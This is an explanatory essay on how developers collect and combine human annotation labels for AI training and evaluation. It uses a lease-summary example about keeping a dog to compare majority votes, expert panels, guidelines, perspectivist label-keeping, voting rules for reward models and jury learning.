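By default, a majority of annotators decides. This is inexpensive and gives every annotator an equal say. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add that a varied group should be more accurate on questions of fact because it is less likely to miss something important. But a vote can uncover a fact only if the voters are answering the same question. If 60% of the available annotators would call the line about dogs an entailment and the rest would call it neutral, a panel of three will choose entailment 65% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 46% of the time. The available annotators may also be unrepresentative. Fleisig, Blodgett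 and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that American crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and that a few prolific people can supply much of a dataset. For this lease, the majority's likely answer would also misinform the tenant.

A housing lawyer would avoid that mistake. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling and want developers to choose a point on it openly. Medical text belongs near the expert end, and a community's own norms belong near the democratic end. Fleisig and colleagues also count lived experience as expertise, so someone who has rented for twenty years might qualify too. But experts tend to answer the question their profession deals with. The lawyer's label depends on a law that isn't in the lease, and a model trained on such labels might apply one country's law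 to another country's leases.

The people who rely on the summary have a different claim, because its mistakes harm them. A tenant who wrongly believes the line may give up a dog, while the annotator who approved the line loses nothing. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group of the people an AI system affects, or letting those people elect representatives. Here the people affected include the landlord, who may want the opposite answer. Tenants are also better able to report what a summary led them to believe than to judge whether that belief is true.

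If the developer writes the rules instead, everyone can see the standard and object to it. Written rules can guide AI graders as well as people, and naming an interpretive strategy usually made AI judges disagree less. But a developer may pick a rule for its own convenience, for example because customers like confident summaries. Annotators who follow a bad rule carefully will repeat the same mistake throughout the dataset.

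The last option is to choose the standard according to the purpose of the task. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label the same object differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether it breaks a rule. In one of the tasks, as Fleisig and colleagues describe it, people were more likely to say that an outfit had certain features than that it broke a dress code defined by those features. Models trained on the factual labels made notable errors about violations. Labels collected to describe a lease may therefore be unsuitable for deciding whom to warn.

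The tenant wants to know whether getting a dog would break the lease, so the legal reading matters and the line is false. The lawyer wants to know what the lease contains and can supply the law separately, which favours the formal reading. The compliance program accuses people of breaking rules, so it should also use the formal reading and enforce a rule only if the lease guarantees it. None of the three purposes supports the majority's likely label.

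Purpose seems the best place to start, because a developer can't pick the right experts or users, or write sensible rules, without knowing what the labels are for. But someone still has to decide the purpose, and one summary can have several. Sometimes a better output removes the conflict between them. For example, "The lease lets you keep one cat and has no rule about dogs" is accurate on all three readings. A tenant might still infer a ban from it, just as they might from the clause itself, so the tenant's version should add that local law allows a dog.

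### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

The instructions to annotators should match the developer's purpose. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know what people believe. Prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply one view, which suits a company that needs a model to enforce its policy. To learn how tenants will understand a lease, a developer could ask renters, "Would you take this clause to mean that you can't keep a dog?" To train the compliance program, the developer would instead tell annotators exactly when to treat a ban as part of the lease.

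Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

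The second group was supposed to apply a standard, but its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. The short definition apparently left people to rely on their own views. If inference works the same way, a developer who gives annotators a one-sentence definition of entailment will unintentionally collect mostly their personal standards. The experiment was about hate speech, though, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for leases.

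Detailed guidelines are hard to write and never cover everything. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021. Many projects also need some of each approach. Fleisig and colleagues describe a picture of a painted bird, which annotators could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They advise saying in advance which variation is acceptable.

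### Should developers keep every label?

Perspectivist researchers object to reducing several people's judgements to one label. As Fleisig and colleagues present the argument, people often disagree because they have different knowledge or experience, and a majority vote discards what the minority knows. Someone who has fought a landlord over a pet clause may be the only annotator who notices that the lease doesn't ban dogs. Developers can go back to that person's answer only if they have kept the individual labels.

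Perspectivists can still reject some labels as invalid. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, defend a perspectivist approach to NLI but separate reasonable differences from likely errors. They accept that one annotator may allow a small unstated addition that a stricter one rejects, but they see an entailment label as a likely error if the annotator chose it because the two sentences share many words.

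The four annotators in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found many mistakes in their own labels when they reviewed them. They had explained their labels, and at least a month later they judged the explanations without being told who had written which. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, but 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) had at least one label that nobody who had chosen it still defended.

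Annotators sometimes withdraw labels that weren't plain mistakes. In one example, the premise is that the cost of newspaper inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, then rejected that explanation on the second look, while two colleagues accepted it. The first annotator may have noticed that "as low as" sets no upper limit, or may have become stricter.

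Removing the withdrawn labels raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50. Going further and removing labels that most colleagues rejected would be harder to justify as error correction, because discarding minority views guarantees more agreement. After the withdrawals, pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so errors explain only part of the disagreement.

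Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgements to see whether some people are consistently harder to satisfy. They modelled the chance that judge k accepts labeller i's explanation for item j:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + labeller i + judge k + item j + pairing of i and k

The baseline corresponds to a 90% chance of acceptance. Judges varied with a standard deviation of 1.08 on this scale, slightly more than items (0.97) and far more than labellers (0.13). A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept a typical explanation about 76% of the time, and one that much more lenient would accept it about 97% of the time.

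This is some of the most direct evidence that strictness is a stable trait of individual annotators, although it comes from only four people. Certain pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations unusually often or unusually rarely. The pairs include people judging their own work, which may explain part of this. Chew and colleagues warn that such patterns don't prove that several answers are right, because two people can agree reliably by sharing a bad habit.

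### Counting the votes

A developer who keeps every label still has to turn them into something a model can learn from. Conitzer and colleagues use an example with 23 voters and three candidates to show how much the outcome depends on the method. Three possible lines from the lease summary can stand in for the candidates: direct ("You can't keep a dog"), careful ("The lease has no rule about dogs") and advice ("Ask before getting a dog").

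| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Direct | Careful | Advice |
| 4 | Direct | Advice | Careful |
| 9 | Careful | Advice | Direct |
| 4 | Advice | Direct | Careful |
| 2 | Advice | Careful | Direct |

The same 23 rankings can make any of the three lines the winner:

- **Borda count.** Each first choice earns two points and each second choice one. Advice wins with 25 points, against 24 for careful and 20 for direct.
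- **Instant run-off.** Advice has the fewest first choices, so it drops out and its votes pass to those annotators' second choices. Direct then beats careful by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs.** Majorities prefer direct to careful (12 to 11), careful to advice (13 to 10) and advice to direct (15 to 8), which is a circle. The method ignores the narrowest of these results, and careful wins.

Standard reward-model training, which behaves like the Borda count, would score advice highest. According to Halpern and colleagues, taking a majority vote on each pair before training instead produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win. Each answer wins one here, so all three would tie.

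Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit step in which a group of annotators ranks the answers and a published rule combines the rankings before they are used to train the reward model. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the result. Still, a rule can be chosen to suit the problem. Suppose a strict annotator honestly rates a summary 3 out of 10 and expects two colleagues to each give it 6. Giving it 0 instead would lower the average from 5 to 4 but leave the median at 6.

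These methods treat the annotators' rankings as preferences to be balanced. That makes sense for judging which line tenants would find most helpful, but a vote can't settle whether the lease allows a dog.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer collect labels first and decide afterwards whose judgements count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The model predicts how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. A user then fills the twelve seats on a jury by specifying jurors' characteristics, such as two Black women or three conservatives. The system draws 100 juries that match this specification, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of those averages.

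Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries and analysed 16 of those juries. In the original data, the average comment's annotators were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changed decisions were mostly on divisive comments: two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on those comments and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

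Some of that 13.6% may come from the standard classifier's different way of making predictions rather than from who was on the jury. A fairer test of composition would run the same jury model with seats filled in the original proportions. The jurors' votes were also predictions, which may differ from how the people being modeled would actually vote.

For inference, a developer would want to fill jury seats by standard instead of by race or gender, which requires knowing each annotator's standard. Even then, a balanced jury might not reach a verdict. Four plain readers, four lawyers and four logicians would split evenly on the line about dogs, and replacing one lawyer with a fifth plain reader would make it an entailment. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict, which would at least show how easily the result could change. They also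 recommend publishing the jury's composition, and warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

### Recording the standard

Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative about the person's values and usable in training. A bare entailment label is natural and usable but reveals little about the annotator's standard. Developers can collect more information in several ways, some more demanding than others.

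The option that takes the least work is to list the permitted background assumptions in the guidelines. For leases, the list might include the meanings of ordinary words but exclude local law and the assumption that a list of permissions is complete. This adds almost no time per item, but someone who knows leases well has to write the list, and annotators will still meet cases it doesn't cover.

Collecting both a strict and a plain label for each item, as Kalouli and colleagues did for SICK, shows directly where the standard matters, but it takes about 50% longer than collecting one label.

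Annotators can also write down the assumption they think is missing. The closest guide to how long this takes is VariErr, where each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 pairs and another 15 hours judging the explanations. Across the four annotators, that comes to about 20 minutes of work per pair. A developer could save most of this time by asking for the assumption only when the strict and plain labels differ.

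Test items help separate careless annotators from those with a different standard. On a control item, such as a lease that says "No dogs", every reader should give the same answer, so a wrong one suggests carelessness. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such items, along with checks on whether annotators agree with themselves, because removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would also remove legitimate views. On calibration items, where readings are known to diverge, a developer should use the answers to record each annotator's standard, not to reject anyone.

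Evaluators should then report results separately for each standard. If 950 of 1,000 lines in a model's summaries follow on the plain reading and 880 on the formal one, at least 70 lines depend on something the leases don't state, and the 95% figure alone would not show this.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) recommends publishing further details, including the number of annotators, their expertise and pay, their instructions, and how their labels were combined. A complete record for the line about dogs, with invented annotators, might look like this:

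| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text shown | The whole lease. Clause 9: "The tenant may keep one cat." No other clause concerns animals |
| Line to check | "You can't keep a dog" |
| Purpose | Deciding which rules the compliance program may enforce |
| Standard and who chose it | Formal reading, chosen by the developer (guidelines, version 3) |
| Permitted background | Ordinary word meanings. No local law, and no assumption that the lease lists every permitted animal |
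| Formal label | Neutral (A, B and C) |
| Plain label | Entailment (A and B), neutral (C) |
| Legal label | Contradiction (D) |
| Assumption behind the plain entailment | The tenant may keep only the animals that the lease mentions |
| Assumption behind the legal label | A tenant may do whatever the lease doesn't forbid |
| Annotators | A, B and C are renters without legal training. D is a local housing lawyer |
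| Test items | All four passed the controls. C refused to read "only" into 9 of 10 calibration items |
| Second look after a month | All four upheld their labels |
| How the labels were combined | Majority of the formal labels, with all the others kept |
| Final label | Neutral, so the program doesn't enforce the line |

The calibration result suggests that C's "neutral" on the plain reading is a habit rather than a slip. If the developer later builds a summariser for tenants, they will already have the legal label and the law it depends on. They could also use the individual labels to train a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, such as the one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). When annotators are split, that distribution can have two peaks.

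### Clearer instructions and higher agreement

Better instructions can make annotators agree more without any of this record-keeping. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images. Three annotators judged each answer that needed human labels. In pilot rounds, some marked answers down over details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as each.

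The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. When three people choose between "correct" and "incorrect", at least two always agree, so the average agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to 83%. Agreement on which of two answers was better also rose, from 0.63 to 0.75 on a related measure. The researchers made several changes to the instructions, so the figures don't show which one helped most.

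The new instructions also set a standard. They required annotators to overlook ambiguous details but to penalise a mathematical solution with a logical gap, even if nothing in it was strictly wrong. Yasunaga and colleagues had good reasons for both choices, but the higher agreement doesn't show that either was right.

If annotators of the lease follow guidelines under which a permission excludes whatever it doesn't mention, they would label the line about dogs an entailment. If the guidelines let tenants do anything the lease doesn't forbid, they would label it a contradiction, and if annotators must add nothing to the text, they would label it neutral. Careful annotators could agree almost perfectly under any of these rules, and kappa would be high each time because it is calculated only from their labels.

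The developer needs evidence from outside the annotation project to find out whether the labels suit tenants. Researchers could train one summariser on each set of labels, show the summaries to tenants, and ask them what they think they are allowed to do. A housing lawyer could then check their answers against the lease and local law. If tenants who read one model's summaries are wrong more often, the labels used to train that model are worse for this purpose, however well the annotators agreed.
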